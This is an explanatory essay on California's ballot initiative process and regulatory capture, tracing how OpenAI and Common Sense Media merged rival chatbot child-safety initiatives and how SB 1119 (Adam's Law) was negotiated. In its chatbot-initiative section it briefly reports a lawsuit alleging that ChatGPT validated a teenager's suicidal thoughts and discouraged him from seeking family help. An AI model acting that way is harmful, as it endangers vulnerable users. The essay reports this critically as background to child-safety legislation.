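# AI Companies as Co-Authors of Safety Rules: Ballot Initiatives and the Risk of Regulatory Capture

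## How a ballot initiative becomes law and what regulatory capture means

A ballot initiative is a proposed law that citizens put before the voters by petition. California adopted the procedure at a special election in October 1911. Governor Hiram Johnson had promised residents a way to make law without the support of the legislature or the governor, according to the California Secretary of State's *Statewide Initiative Guide* (2017). Twenty-one American states now let citizens propose statutes by initiative, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. In economics and political science, regulatory capture means that an industry has steered regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

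OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety, each filed a California ballot initiative on chatbots and children. In January 2026 they merged the two into a single text, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, so OpenAI had helped write a proposed law that would bind it. Whether that amounts to regulatory capture depends partly on who controls an initiative's wording, and when, and partly on how capture is defined.

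### Kinds of initiative

California voters can pass an initiative statute, which is an ordinary law, or a constitutional initiative, which changes the state constitution. Both need a simple majority to pass. To qualify for the ballot, a statute needs signatures equal to 5 per cent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and a constitutional change needs 8 per cent. For 2026, that meant 546,651 and 874,641 signatures. The legislature can alter an initiative statute on its own if its text allows, but it can never do so with a constitutional initiative. CalMatters (2026) wrote that the merged initiative would amend the constitution, but the official title, the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026), ends with "initiative statute".

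California's process is also direct, meaning that a measure with enough signatures goes straight to the voters. In an indirect process, the measure goes first to the legislature, which may enact it without a public vote. Fourteen states have direct initiatives for statutes and nine have indirect ones; two of these states offer both.

### Thirty-five days in which the text can change

A ballot initiative starts with a finished draft. The proponent, the person who files it, may write it alone, hire lawyers, or collect 25 voters' signatures and ask the Legislative Counsel, the legislature's drafting office, to write it. The proponent then sends the draft to the Attorney General with a $2,000 fee, which the state refunds if the measure qualifies for the ballot. Public.Law's *Elections Code section 9001* also requires the proponent to declare under penalty of perjury that he or she is an adult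 citizen living in a California county. A corporation cannot make that declaration, so OpenAI needed a person to file for it. Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)* reports that Thomas Hiltachk, a Sacramento lawyer, filed the initiative "on behalf of OpenAI" on 5 December 2025.

A 30-day public review follows. The Attorney General posts the draft online and accepts written comments from anyone. The comments go to the proponent but are not posted, so anyone else who wants to read them must request them as public records. Under Public.Law's *Elections Code section 9002*, the proponent may amend the draft during the review and for five days after it ends. Every proponent must sign the amendment, and it must be "reasonably germane" to the theme, purpose or subject of the original. Neither the Attorney General nor the legislature can amend the draft, and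 members of the public can only suggest changes.

Hiltachk submitted the merged text in a letter of 8 January 2026, published with Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). This was 34 days after the original filing, and the 30-day comment period had ended. The law provides no second comment period, so the public could comment officially on OpenAI's earlier draft but not on the text that replaced it.

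This was lawful, and a 2016 case shows how much further a proponent may go. Two proponents had filed a measure largely about juvenile justice. Nobody commented online, but the proponents talked to interested groups and to Governor Jerry Brown's staff. In the five-day window after the comment period closed, they deleted most of the measure and added a constitutional amendment on parole for state prisoners of any age convicted of non-violent felonies. The state's association of district attorneys sued, arguing that a comment period is worthless if a proponent can replace the text afterwards. A trial court agreed, but the California Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Brown v. Superior Court of Sacramento County* (2016). In the majority's view, legislators had designed the review to give proponents feedback and had deliberately declined to create a public forum. Proponents are "captains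 of the ship" and may make even sweeping changes if these stay germane to the original measure. A dissenting justice asked whether that left the review rule "an empty shell".

The governor got provisions he supported into the measure by persuading the proponents, since his office gave him no authority over the draft. Any outsider who wants to change an initiative's wording has to persuade the proponent, who can refuse without giving a reason.

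### From title to vote

Once the window for amendments closes, officials describe the measure but cannot change it, which gives voters an account that the campaign did not write. The Legislative Analyst, who is the legislature's fiscal adviser, and the Department of Finance have 50 days from filing to estimate its cost. An amendment on the last possible day leaves them only 15 days. The Attorney General then has 15 days to write the title and summary that must appear on every petition. For the merged initiative, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026) estimated the state's costs at between millions and tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly for regulation and enforcement.

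The legislature may hold hearings on an initiative once the title is ready, and it must hold them once the proponent certifies a quarter of the required signatures, but it cannot amend the measure or keep it off the ballot. In a letter that Common Cause (2026) published, eight advocates for child safety and technology accountability objected to the merged initiative clause by clause. They sent the letter to four committee chairs on 4 February. The chairs could not change the text, so the advocates could only ask them to "rigorously scrutinize" the measure and hope that it would prompt better bills. A request to strike a clause would have had to go to Hiltachk, whose power to amend had lapsed weeks before. After that point, a proponent who wants different wording has to file a new initiative.

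Proponents may gather signatures for up to 180 days, though the election calendar usually leaves them less time. The Secretary of State must certify a measure 131 days before the general election, which in 2026 meant 25 June. County officials first check a random sample of the signatures. If the sample indicates fewer than 95 per cent of the required number, the measure fails. If it indicates more than 110 per cent, the measure qualifies. For results in between, officials must check every signature. The Secretary of State advised proponents to submit petitions by 17 April if they expected to qualify on the sample, and by 12 January if they might need the full check. The merged initiative received its title on 10 February, so its backers had about 66 days to gather enough signatures to qualify on the sample and meet the recommended April date.

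Collecting signatures that quickly is expensive. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* reports that California campaigns paid an average of $15.08 per required signature in 2024. At that price, 546,651 signatures cost about $8.2 million. The signature requirement was meant to show public support, but it seems to test a sponsor's budget at least as much.

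An initiative passes with a simple majority of the vote. Under Justia's *California Constitution, Article II, Section 10*, an approved statute takes effect on the fifth day after the Secretary of State files the official result, unless the measure sets a later date. The governor cannot veto it. Most initiatives that reach the ballot fail. In *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025) counted 401 on the ballot since the process began, and voters passed 35 per cent of them.

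### Conflict clauses and withdrawal

Voters sometimes approve two measures on the same subject in the same election. If provisions conflict, the state constitution gives priority to those of the measure with more yes votes. In June 1988 voters passed two campaign finance initiatives, Propositions 68 and 73, and Proposition 73 received more votes. The state's campaign finance regulator and an appeal court both tried to keep the parts of Proposition 68 that did not conflict with Proposition 73. In *Taxpayers to Limit Campaign Spending v. Fair Pol. Practices Com* (Eagleson, 1990), a majority of the state supreme court rejected that approach. If two initiatives are all-or-nothing alternatives, or if each sets up a comprehensive scheme for the same subject, officials may enforce only the one with more votes. Combining them could leave the state with a patchwork of rules that no voter had chosen.

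A conflict clause lets a ballot measure void a rival entirely if it wins more votes. Section 4(c) of the merged initiative would have treated any other measure "relating to the same subject" on the same ballot as conflicting, and voided it if it drew fewer yes votes. If a strict safety measure won 55 per cent and a mild one with such a clause won 58, the whole of the strict measure would be void, including any part that the mild one did not address. An industry that fears a popular measure therefore has a reason to file a softer rival, known as a counter-initiative. It can defeat the strict measure by passing its own with more votes, without persuading voters that the strict one is bad. Opponents of Proposition 73 made this accusation in 1988, calling the measure a "Trick Designed to Defeat the Real Campaign Reform". The clause applies only to measures on the same ballot, so it does not stop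 the legislature from passing a bill.

Sponsors can also use a measure's provisions to counter a rival measure. The California Secretary of State (2026) certified nine initiatives for the November ballot, including a one-time tax on fortunes above $1 billion. Another would prohibit new state taxes on personal property, which it defines to include financial assets and business interests. The prohibition expressly covers taxes on the same ballot.

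A proponent can also withdraw a measure. In 2026 proponents could do so until 5 p.m. on 25 June, even if all the measure's signatures had been verified, as the California Association of Realtors' *Ballot Basics* explains. The only other states that allow withdrawal so late are Colorado, Idaho and Nevada, according to Ballotpedia's *States where qualified ballot initiatives can be withdrawn*. The people who signed the petition have no say, although the petition form must warn them that this can happen. Klaus and colleagues call this option an "offramp", which legislators created about a decade ago to leave room for compromise. It is a crime to solicit money or anything else of value for withdrawing a filed initiative, so proponents usually withdraw in exchange for a bill.

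### How the wording of a bill changes

Legislators lose control of their drafts far more easily than initiative proponents do. In 2025 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the state assembly, carried AB 1064, a bill to keep certain high-risk AI systems away from children. One senate committee approved it by 11 votes to 1. The next committee amended it on 29 August, according to an addendum to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). By the time the bill reached the governor, the senate had narrowed it to cover only companion chatbots that foreseeably engage in the most harmful behaviour. Analysts for the California Legislature (2025) wrote that the senate had removed provisions and applications "that raised opposition concerns". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the narrowed bill.

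People other than the author could rewrite or stop the bill at each of these stages, and staff published analyses along the way. Such analyses also list a bill's supporters and opponents. The California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, on a 2026 chatbot bill, names Encode AI, an advocacy group, among the supporters and the Children's Advocacy Institute among the opponents. This process doesn't guarantee a stronger law. Opponents stripped provisions from AB 1064 through the same openings that let a parents' group ask for a tougher clause. The legislative route has the narrower advantage that no interested party can settle the text alone and then ask the state's voters to accept or reject it whole.

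### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic statement of regulatory capture. Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit, whereas economists had commonly assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. The state can grant subsidies, keep out competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices, and an industry can offer votes and money in return. The industry tends to have more influence than the public because each firm has a great deal at stake and each consumer very little. On this account, captured regulation can be strict. A demanding licence may benefit established firms if they already meet its requirements and newcomers cannot afford to.

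Stigler's theory explains why capture might be common, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular rule is a case of it, since many good rules also benefit particular groups. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, proposed a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture must first state what the public interest is, in a form that others can dispute. They must then show that the rule shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the rule still does some good but less than it should.

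In a hypothetical case, a state is writing a safety rule for electric scooters after a series of battery fires, and everyone agrees that the public interest lies in fewer fires at a tolerable price. The draft requires a heat test for each battery. The largest manufacturer sends engineers to the committee with data showing that most fires start with a faulty charger, and it asks for a charging test instead, which is also cheaper. The committee agrees, and fires fall further than they would have under the first draft. The company acted to save money and got the wording changed, but the change moved the rule towards the public interest, so under this test there was no capture.

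If the same company asks for an exemption for every model already on sale, knowing that those models cause most of the fires, and the committee grants it, that is regulatory capture. If the committee had come up with the exemption itself to spare its inspectors some work, the rule would be just as bad and would please the company just as much, but the committee would be at fault.

When a company has drafted an initiative, action and intent are the easy parts of the test to establish. The company's lawyer signed the filing, and the intent to influence the rule is plain. Whether the text departs from the public interest is still in dispute, and the answer depends on what the text is compared with. A measure can be stricter than the law in force and still weaker than the bill that legislators would otherwise have passed. The Legislative Analyst's Office listed the new duties the merged initiative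 would have created, such as annual audits and parental controls, while the signers of the letter that Common Cause published compared it with California's general consumer protections and found exemptions. A yes vote would not have settled the question either, because voters can choose only between the texts on their ballot and existing law, even if a better draft exists that nobody has paid to qualify.

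### Four roles for a company

A company can take part in lawmaking as a funder, lobbyist, co-author or sole author. A funder pays for signatures or advertising to support a text that somebody else wrote. In one case, the backers of another 2025 AI initiative, aimed at nonprofit research organisations that become businesses, posted an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others for money. A funder who will pay only if the wording changes is also lobbying. A lobbyist tries to persuade whoever controls the draft, whether a committee or, as in Governor Brown's case, a proponent.

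A sole author has direct control over the wording, and a co-author shares that control with another party. OpenAI wrote its December filing alone and co-authored the January text. Control over the wording is separate from regulatory capture, because a sole author can write a sound rule and a lobbyist can ruin a good bill that someone else wrote.

The label "co-author" overstates Common Sense Media's legal position in the merged initiative. In the January letter Hiltachk wrote "I am the proponent of the measure", and the California Secretary of State listed no other proponent. Common Sense Media's role in the wording rested on its agreement with OpenAI, and election law did not require its signature.

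## The California chatbot initiatives of 2025 and 2026

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. That year California's legislators were working on two bills about companion chatbots, state senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064. Companion chatbots are AI systems that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. The definition can cover general-purpose products such as ChatGPT as well as apps sold as virtual friends.

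Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reports that several trade groups first opposed both bills, then backed SB 243 as the alternative to AB 1064 after winning concessions on SB 243's stricter requirements. An independent audit was among the requirements dropped. TechNet, a technology trade association, later wrote that legislators had removed it after "industry engagement", in comments included in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). OpenAI's lobbyists actively opposed AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*.

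On 13 October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children away from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual talk with them. He wrote that the bill might end up banning minors from these products altogether, and he promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026.

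Common Sense Media had sponsored AB 1064, which in California means promoting a bill from outside the legislature. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), published the day of the veto, the group blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign by technology companies.

### Two rival filings

Then, on 22 October, Jim Steyer, the founder and chief executive of Common Sense Media, filed a ballot initiative called the California Kids AI Safety Act. According to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, the initiative reused much of AB 1064's language. It also went further than the bill in places, for example by proposing to ban smartphones in schools.

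OpenAI's measure, filed on 5 December through the lawyer Thomas Hiltachk, was much milder. CalMatters reported that it largely repeated what SB 243 already required. Both measures had conflict clauses, so OpenAI's could have overridden the stricter one. Critics accused OpenAI of filing its measure for that purpose.

In December 2025, ArcaMax, a news syndication site, counted 44 active initiatives in California, a handful of them about AI. Besides the chatbot measures, one initiative would have created a state commission with power to slow or stop the development of AI models that its members suspected of posing a catastrophic risk. Two others would have required nonprofits that restructure as for-profit companies, as OpenAI had planned to do, to devote their assets to the benefit of humanity. None of these was among the nine initiatives that the Secretary of State certified for the November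 2026 ballot.

### The merger

Hiltachk submitted the merged text on 8 January 2026, and the two organisations announced it the next day. Steyer and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, presented it to reporters. Press accounts mention no other AI company as a party to the merger. Child-safety and consumer groups that had worked with Common Sense Media on earlier bills were also absent. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, John Bennett complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone. Bennett directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), a project of California Common Cause.

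The two organisations gave the public a simpler account of who wrote the measure than the filing supports. In its announcement, Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the author and OpenAI as a supporter. But the new text was an amendment to OpenAI's own December initiative, and OpenAI's lawyer was its only proponent. Common Sense Media had also given up parts of its original proposal, including the school smartphone ban and the rule against minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* reported that the private right of action, which would have let individuals sue, was gone too. OpenAI accepted independent audits and limits on advertising to children, among other duties. Common Sense Media may well have drafted most of the words, but these changes look like the result of a negotiation.

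Lehane told reporters that Common Sense Media had credibility with parents, voters and lawmakers, and that OpenAI needed public trust as a "societal license" to operate. He hoped other states would copy the measure. Steyer cited polls in which large majorities of Californians of every party favoured stronger protections. He said he would rather the legislature pass something similar quickly, to save the cost of a campaign.

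OpenAI was to pay much of that cost. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* cites a January Wall Street Journal report that the company had pledged $10 million. Signatures were likely to cost about $8.2 million, so the pledge was enough to reach the ballot but would have left less than $2 million for persuading voters.

The legislators who had carried the 2025 bills responded politely to the merger but made clear that they still meant to legislate. Bauer-Kahan was pleased that the two sides were working together, but told KQED that the legislature's role "remains unchanged". Padilla called the measure a significant breakthrough, but argued that the matter belonged with lawmakers and the governor, whose process was open to everyone with a stake in it.

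Padilla also objected to putting chatbot rules in the state constitution, where later legislators would struggle to revise them. Ballotpedia's *California Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Minors Initiative (2026)* confirms that the measure was an initiative statute rather than a constitutional amendment, but his concern still partly applies because legislators can find a voter-approved statute hard to change as well.

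### Objections and shelving

CITED and another advocacy group, Tech Oversight California, circulated the 4 February letter in which eight advocates asked lawmakers to scrutinise the measure. The advocates argued that it would weaken Californians' existing protections. Common Sense Media did not directly address their points when it replied the next day, but told reporters that the measure would be the country's strongest law on AI and young people, whether voters or legislators passed it.

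The backers had planned to start gathering signatures in February. The Attorney General issued the title and summary on February 10. Two days later, the advocacy groups Encode AI and Fairplay welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead. In a joint statement (Fairplay, 2026), they said a broad coalition had been ready to oppose the initiative, and they promised to fight any bill that copied it.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media had put the measure on hold but had not withdrawn it. Hiltachk still had an initiative with an official title, and backers with money could have begun circulating petitions for it. On 18 March, a month before the recommended date for submitting signatures, a larger coalition wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure.

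One of the signers was the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group. EPIC (2026) summarised the coalition's objections that the protections were too narrow, that families would find it harder to sue, and that a company should not write the rules for harms it is accused of causing. The signers noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that the families linked to ChatGPT. They also cited OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million users a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. That figure indicates how many people a chatbot rule could affect, but it does not measure how often ChatGPT makes things worse for them.

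### The coalition that OpenAI funded

While these groups were organising against the initiative, OpenAI was paying for a coalition of its own. On 1 April 2026 the San Francisco Standard reported that child-safety organisations had lent their names to the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition without realising that OpenAI was behind it. According to Gizmodo, the newspaper found that OpenAI "entirely funded" the coalition. The emails inviting groups to join did not make this clear, and the marketing on the coalition's website did not mention OpenAI. One nonprofit leader, whom the Standard did not name, called the emails "pretty misleading" but stopped short of calling them lies.

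Lawyers working for OpenAI founded the coalition, according to Futurism, which also drew on the Standard's reporting. At least two groups left after learning of the OpenAI connection, and Josh Golin of Fairplay declined to join.

The most detailed retelling is on the blog of Mysterium VPN, a software vendor, and its specifics warrant more caution than the central finding. It says three OpenAI lawyers legally formed the coalition on 8 January, the day Hiltachk submitted the merged text. Emails to child-safety groups in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense", while OpenAI's name appeared in the small print of a flyer. The coalition launched publicly on 17 March, the day before its critics sent their letter, and two of its fourteen members later resigned.

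OpenAI had been open about supporting the initiative itself, which it announced jointly with Common Sense Media in January, but a group could have known about that announcement without knowing who was paying for the coalition. News coverage added to the confusion. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* recounts an NBC Bay Area report in which OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition. A viewer would have taken the coalition for an existing group of parents and teachers that had won over a technology company, when in fact the company had recruited the groups if its lawyers founded the coalition.

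By March the coalition was asking groups to endorse a list of policy priorities instead of the shelved initiative. The Standard considered the list vague and fairly uncontroversial, and some of the groups might have signed even with full information. Their endorsements were still valuable to OpenAI, because lawmakers considering a children's safety bill are likely to give more weight to child-safety groups than to a company the bill would regulate. OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment before the article appeared.

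### The negotiation of Adam's Law

The legislature's replacement for the initiative was a pair of matching bills, Padilla's SB 1119 and AB 2023, by Bauer-Kahan and her assembly colleague Buffy Wicks. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI Chatbots* (2026), dated 26 March, Steyer, who had announced the joint measure with OpenAI eleven weeks earlier, welcomed the bills and said that the three legislators were doing "what the industry has refused to do". In April, when the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026) reported on the bills' progress, Bauer-Kahan said that no chatbot platform had yet been held accountable for its failures.

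SB 1119 nonetheless sought to build on the initiative's framework of age checks, risk assessments and audits, according to an analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 1 July. It also let injured children sue, which the merged initiative had not. The staff added that the bill's supporters and opponents appeared to agree that the legislature was a far better place than the ballot to settle the issue. The staff were hardly neutral on that point, since Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee and was one of the bill's authors, but the positions they recorded are consistent with their claim.

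Common Sense Media and Encode AI supported SB 1119, though Encode AI wanted it to be stronger. Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute would support it only if legislators amended it. Most of the organised opposition came from business associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which asked for changes. They objected to the cost of annual audits and risk assessments, and to terms such as "excessively sycophantic", which they considered too subjective to apply. TechNet complained that the audit requirement it had helped to remove from SB 243 was back. No large AI developer appeared under its own name among the supporters or opponents.

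Developers also took part in negotiations over the bill. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift on state AI regulations* (Forlini, 2026), published in the business magazine Fortune, gives the fullest account of the talks. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, worked on the bill with Padilla, Wicks and Bauer-Kahan. People familiar with the negotiations described them as intense and sometimes heated, though the source Forlini quotes could not disclose which points caused the most trouble. OpenAI described its role as educational, saying it explained how current models work and how a chatbot differs from a social media feed.

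Representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that they were "equally involved", each with its own arguments. The word "equally" calls for some caution, because OpenAI had a reason to present its role as no larger than anyone else's. Still, the presence of several competitors distinguishes these talks from the merger.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company getting a specific result. Forlini reports that it negotiated an exemption on the ground that it does not allow users under 18. The version that the assembly committee analysed in July excluded only universities and employers that offer chatbots to their own students or staff from the definition of an operator. If Anthropic's exemption depends on an explicit clause, legislators must have added it during the last two months. The exemption is sensible in that a children's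 safety law is less necessary where children are not allowed, but the strength of that argument depends on how effectively a company keeps them out.

The Office of Senator Steve Padilla instead credited the three legislators and the families and children's advocates who worked "side by side" with them, though both accounts can be true. Unlike in January, the companies were arguing with elected officials who controlled the text, and the advocates whom the merger had left out could also press those officials. The public could read the committee's analysis of the bill and its list of declared positions, but had to learn from journalists that five AI companies were in the talks.

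OpenAI was still lobbying in the last week of August, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to speak with Newsom to influence the legislation, according to a Politico report recounted in *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids' AI Chatbot Safety Bill Passed* (Novak, 2026). The legislature passed SB 1119 on 31 August. The same day, OpenAI endorsed the bill and published a letter urging the governor to sign it.

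OpenAI linked the bill to its own work on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026). The statement also hints at what OpenAI had cared about in the negotiation. O'Leary praised policymakers for seeking to preserve "responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory feature", which carries information from one conversation into the next. Under the July version, a child's chatbot would have deleted each conversation within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let it keep a memory.

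The endorsement was a marked change of position. In 2025 OpenAI had argued that state AI laws would cause confusion and burden companies, and Lehane had written favourably about a proposed federal moratorium on them. By September 2026 O'Leary was predicting that California's law would set the standard for young people's safety with AI.

Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September, and it became Chapter 190 of that year's statutes (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). It was one of 13 bills on children's online safety he signed that day (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). The legislators named SB 1119 Adam's Law, and Adam Raine's parents, who had sued OpenAI over his death, publicly thanked them for passing it. OpenAI expects to stay involved. In her statement of support, O'Leary wrote that further study and collaboration while the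 state implements the law could "help improve key provisions".

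## The case for letting companies help write safety rules

Jim Steyer and Chris Lehane came to the January merger with different aims. Steyer wanted to avoid a repeat of social media, which in his view nobody regulated until it was everywhere. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids* (2025), he recalled deciding, as soon as OpenAI announced ChatGPT, to push for rules on AI companies. Lehane wanted rules that match from state to state. In an opinion piece, Lehane (2026) noted that New York had moved to align its RAISE Act with SB 53, California's law on advanced AI models, and argued that doing the same for young people's safety would "create clear expectations for industry".

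There are four broader arguments for co-authorship, most of which appear in the two men's statements or in OpenAI's letter on SB 1119. First, companies know what is technically feasible. Second, a rule they accept becomes law sooner and faces fewer lawsuits. Third, voters consider one agreed measure instead of two conflicting ones. Fourth, an initiative can succeed where a governor or legislature has blocked a bill.

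### What companies know

Legislators drafting a chatbot rule have to guess how the product will behave under it. The legal scholar Reiss (2012) argued that industry can help regulators avoid unintended harm. In her view, determining whether a close relationship between the two serves the public requires evidence, not just accusations of capture.

For example, the disputed proposal to limit a chatbot's memory of children's conversations to 48 hours may have a drawback that a legislator could easily miss. In its letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2026) said that memory lets ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and "recognize concerning patterns". If that is right, a rule meant to protect privacy could make it harder to notice when a teenager mentions self-harm on Monday and again on Friday.

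Memory presumably also makes ChatGPT more useful and keeps people coming back, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to defend it. Outsiders cannot easily check how much safety the feature adds. Supporters of co-authorship can reply that legislators should then question the company more closely and bring in other experts, because they would know even less if they shut the company out. That is fair, but it supports consultation more than co-authorship, since OpenAI made its case to legislators who were free to reject it.

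### Speed and durability

A company that accepts a rule has no reason to lobby against it and less reason to challenge it in court. California's two attempts at a strict chatbot law seem to fit this argument, since Newsom vetoed the bill OpenAI opposed and signed the one it endorsed. But the two bills had different texts, and OpenAI endorsed the second on the day it passed. The company may have been backing a bill that would have become law anyway.

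There is less evidence about lawsuits. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency began inviting companies and public-interest groups to negotiate some of its standards. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) reports in a note that observers generally welcomed this as an improvement on rule-making through litigation, though some criticised the talks as a "closed shop". The note describes the scheme's reputation but does not count lawsuits. In California, one company's consent also would not stop a competitor or a trade association from suing.

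Critics can also say that a company readily accepts a rule that requires little of it. OpenAI's letter offers some support for this, because by OpenAI's own account it was already doing much of what SB 1119 would require. The letter lists the bill's main duties and then describes ChatGPT for Teens, which already has stronger default protections on self-harm and eating disorders, parental controls, and alerts to parents in high-risk situations. OpenAI also said that its published rules for under-18s already prohibit romantic engagement and encouraging emotional dependence.

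A company can drop a voluntary policy whenever it likes. Putting the policy into law removes that option and extends the requirements to competitors that never had such a policy. This argument is strong if the law provides for independent checks and real penalties, because otherwise the company still judges its own compliance.

Leaving critics out of negotiations saves time only if they cannot reopen the deal. OpenAI and Common Sense Media quickly agreed on a merged text without the other child-safety groups, but within five weeks those groups' opposition had helped to stall it. Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, describe the same problem in pollution control. A company and a regulator agree on a plan, and the company buys the equipment. Then an environmental group that was not in the talks protests, and the regulator makes the company adopt the group's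 solution as well.

### One measure instead of two

Steyer's main public reason for the merger, given in Common Sense Media's announcement, was to avoid confusing voters "with competing measures." The risk was real, because both original measures had conflict clauses. A parent who voted for both for extra protection could have helped the milder measure cancel the stricter one.

But OpenAI created that risk by filing second. If filing a rival measure lets a company help write the final text, other companies have a reason to file their own.

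Steyer could answer that refusing to negotiate would not have made OpenAI's measure disappear, and that technology companies had already shown they could spend heavily on ballot initiatives. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other gig-work companies put $200 million into a successful initiative on their own industry, a campaign that CalMatters contrasted with OpenAI's willingness to compromise. This is a reasonable defence of Steyer's decision, but a weaker defence of co-authorship in general, since it depends on the company being able to threaten something worse.

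### Getting past a veto

Newsom's veto of AB 1064 gave Common Sense Media a reason to turn to the ballot, where a governor has no veto. In *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Bruce Reed, the group's head of AI, described passing protections for children as an "uphill battle" in every state legislature, despite overwhelming public support. He blamed pressure from the industry.

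California's legislature was making progress, though. It had passed AB 1064, and on the day of the merger Steyer told Axios and other outlets that he expected lawmakers to produce a comparable package "very soon". By late April, several key committees had approved SB 1119 and its companion bill, according to the office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks.

In January, nobody could be sure that Newsom would sign the next bill, so it made sense to keep an initiative in reserve. Steyer told KQED that he would use any strategy or combination of strategies that put protections into law. But Common Sense Media already had its own initiative, which the governor could not have vetoed either. OpenAI's participation added money and removed a likely opponent.

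### Tripartism

None of the four arguments explains how the public can get the benefits of a company's cooperation without regulatory capture. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed an answer they called tripartism, first in the 1991 article and then at greater length in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They observe that when the same inspector deals with the same company for years, the two learn to trust each other and solve problems cheaply, but this familiarity also makes capture and bribery easier. Governments often respond by rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion, which damages the cooperation too.

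They analyse the problem using a game devised by the political scientist John Scholz. A company can comply with a pollution law in good faith or evade it. The regulator can enforce the law flexibly, overlooking technical breaches, or insist on every detail. The figures below are Scholz's illustration of the yearly results.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 100 tons of pollution removed; company pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; company pays $4 million |
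| Company evades | 50 tons removed; company pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; company pays $3 million |

Whatever the other side does, the company saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes 25 more tons by being strict. If the company therefore evades and the regulator is strict, they remove 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, though both would have preferred 100 tons at $2 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which individually sensible choices leave both players worse off.

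A regulator and a company can sustain cooperation if they deal with each other repeatedly. Each side can play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move. A company that evades the rules this year faces strict enforcement next year. Cooperation is stable if each side gives the next round enough weight relative to the present one. That weight must exceed both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S), where T is a player's payoff from exploiting a cooperative partner, R the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual hostility and S from being exploited. With Scholz's figures, both fractions equal one half. A player gives the next round less weight if it is impatient or doubts that there will be one.

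Ayres and Braithwaite then add capture to the game. A captured regulator partly adopts the company's interests, so its payoff becomes α × (company's payoff) + (1 − α) × (public's payoff). At α = 0 there is no capture, and at α = 1 the regulator cares only about the company. They use "capture" more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do, because their definition includes capture that benefits the public. A regulator with a little sympathy for the company will not punish it for technical breaches when it is complying in good faith. They call this "efficient capture" and consider values of α up to one half desirable, but capture does harm when the regulator stops punishing evasion.

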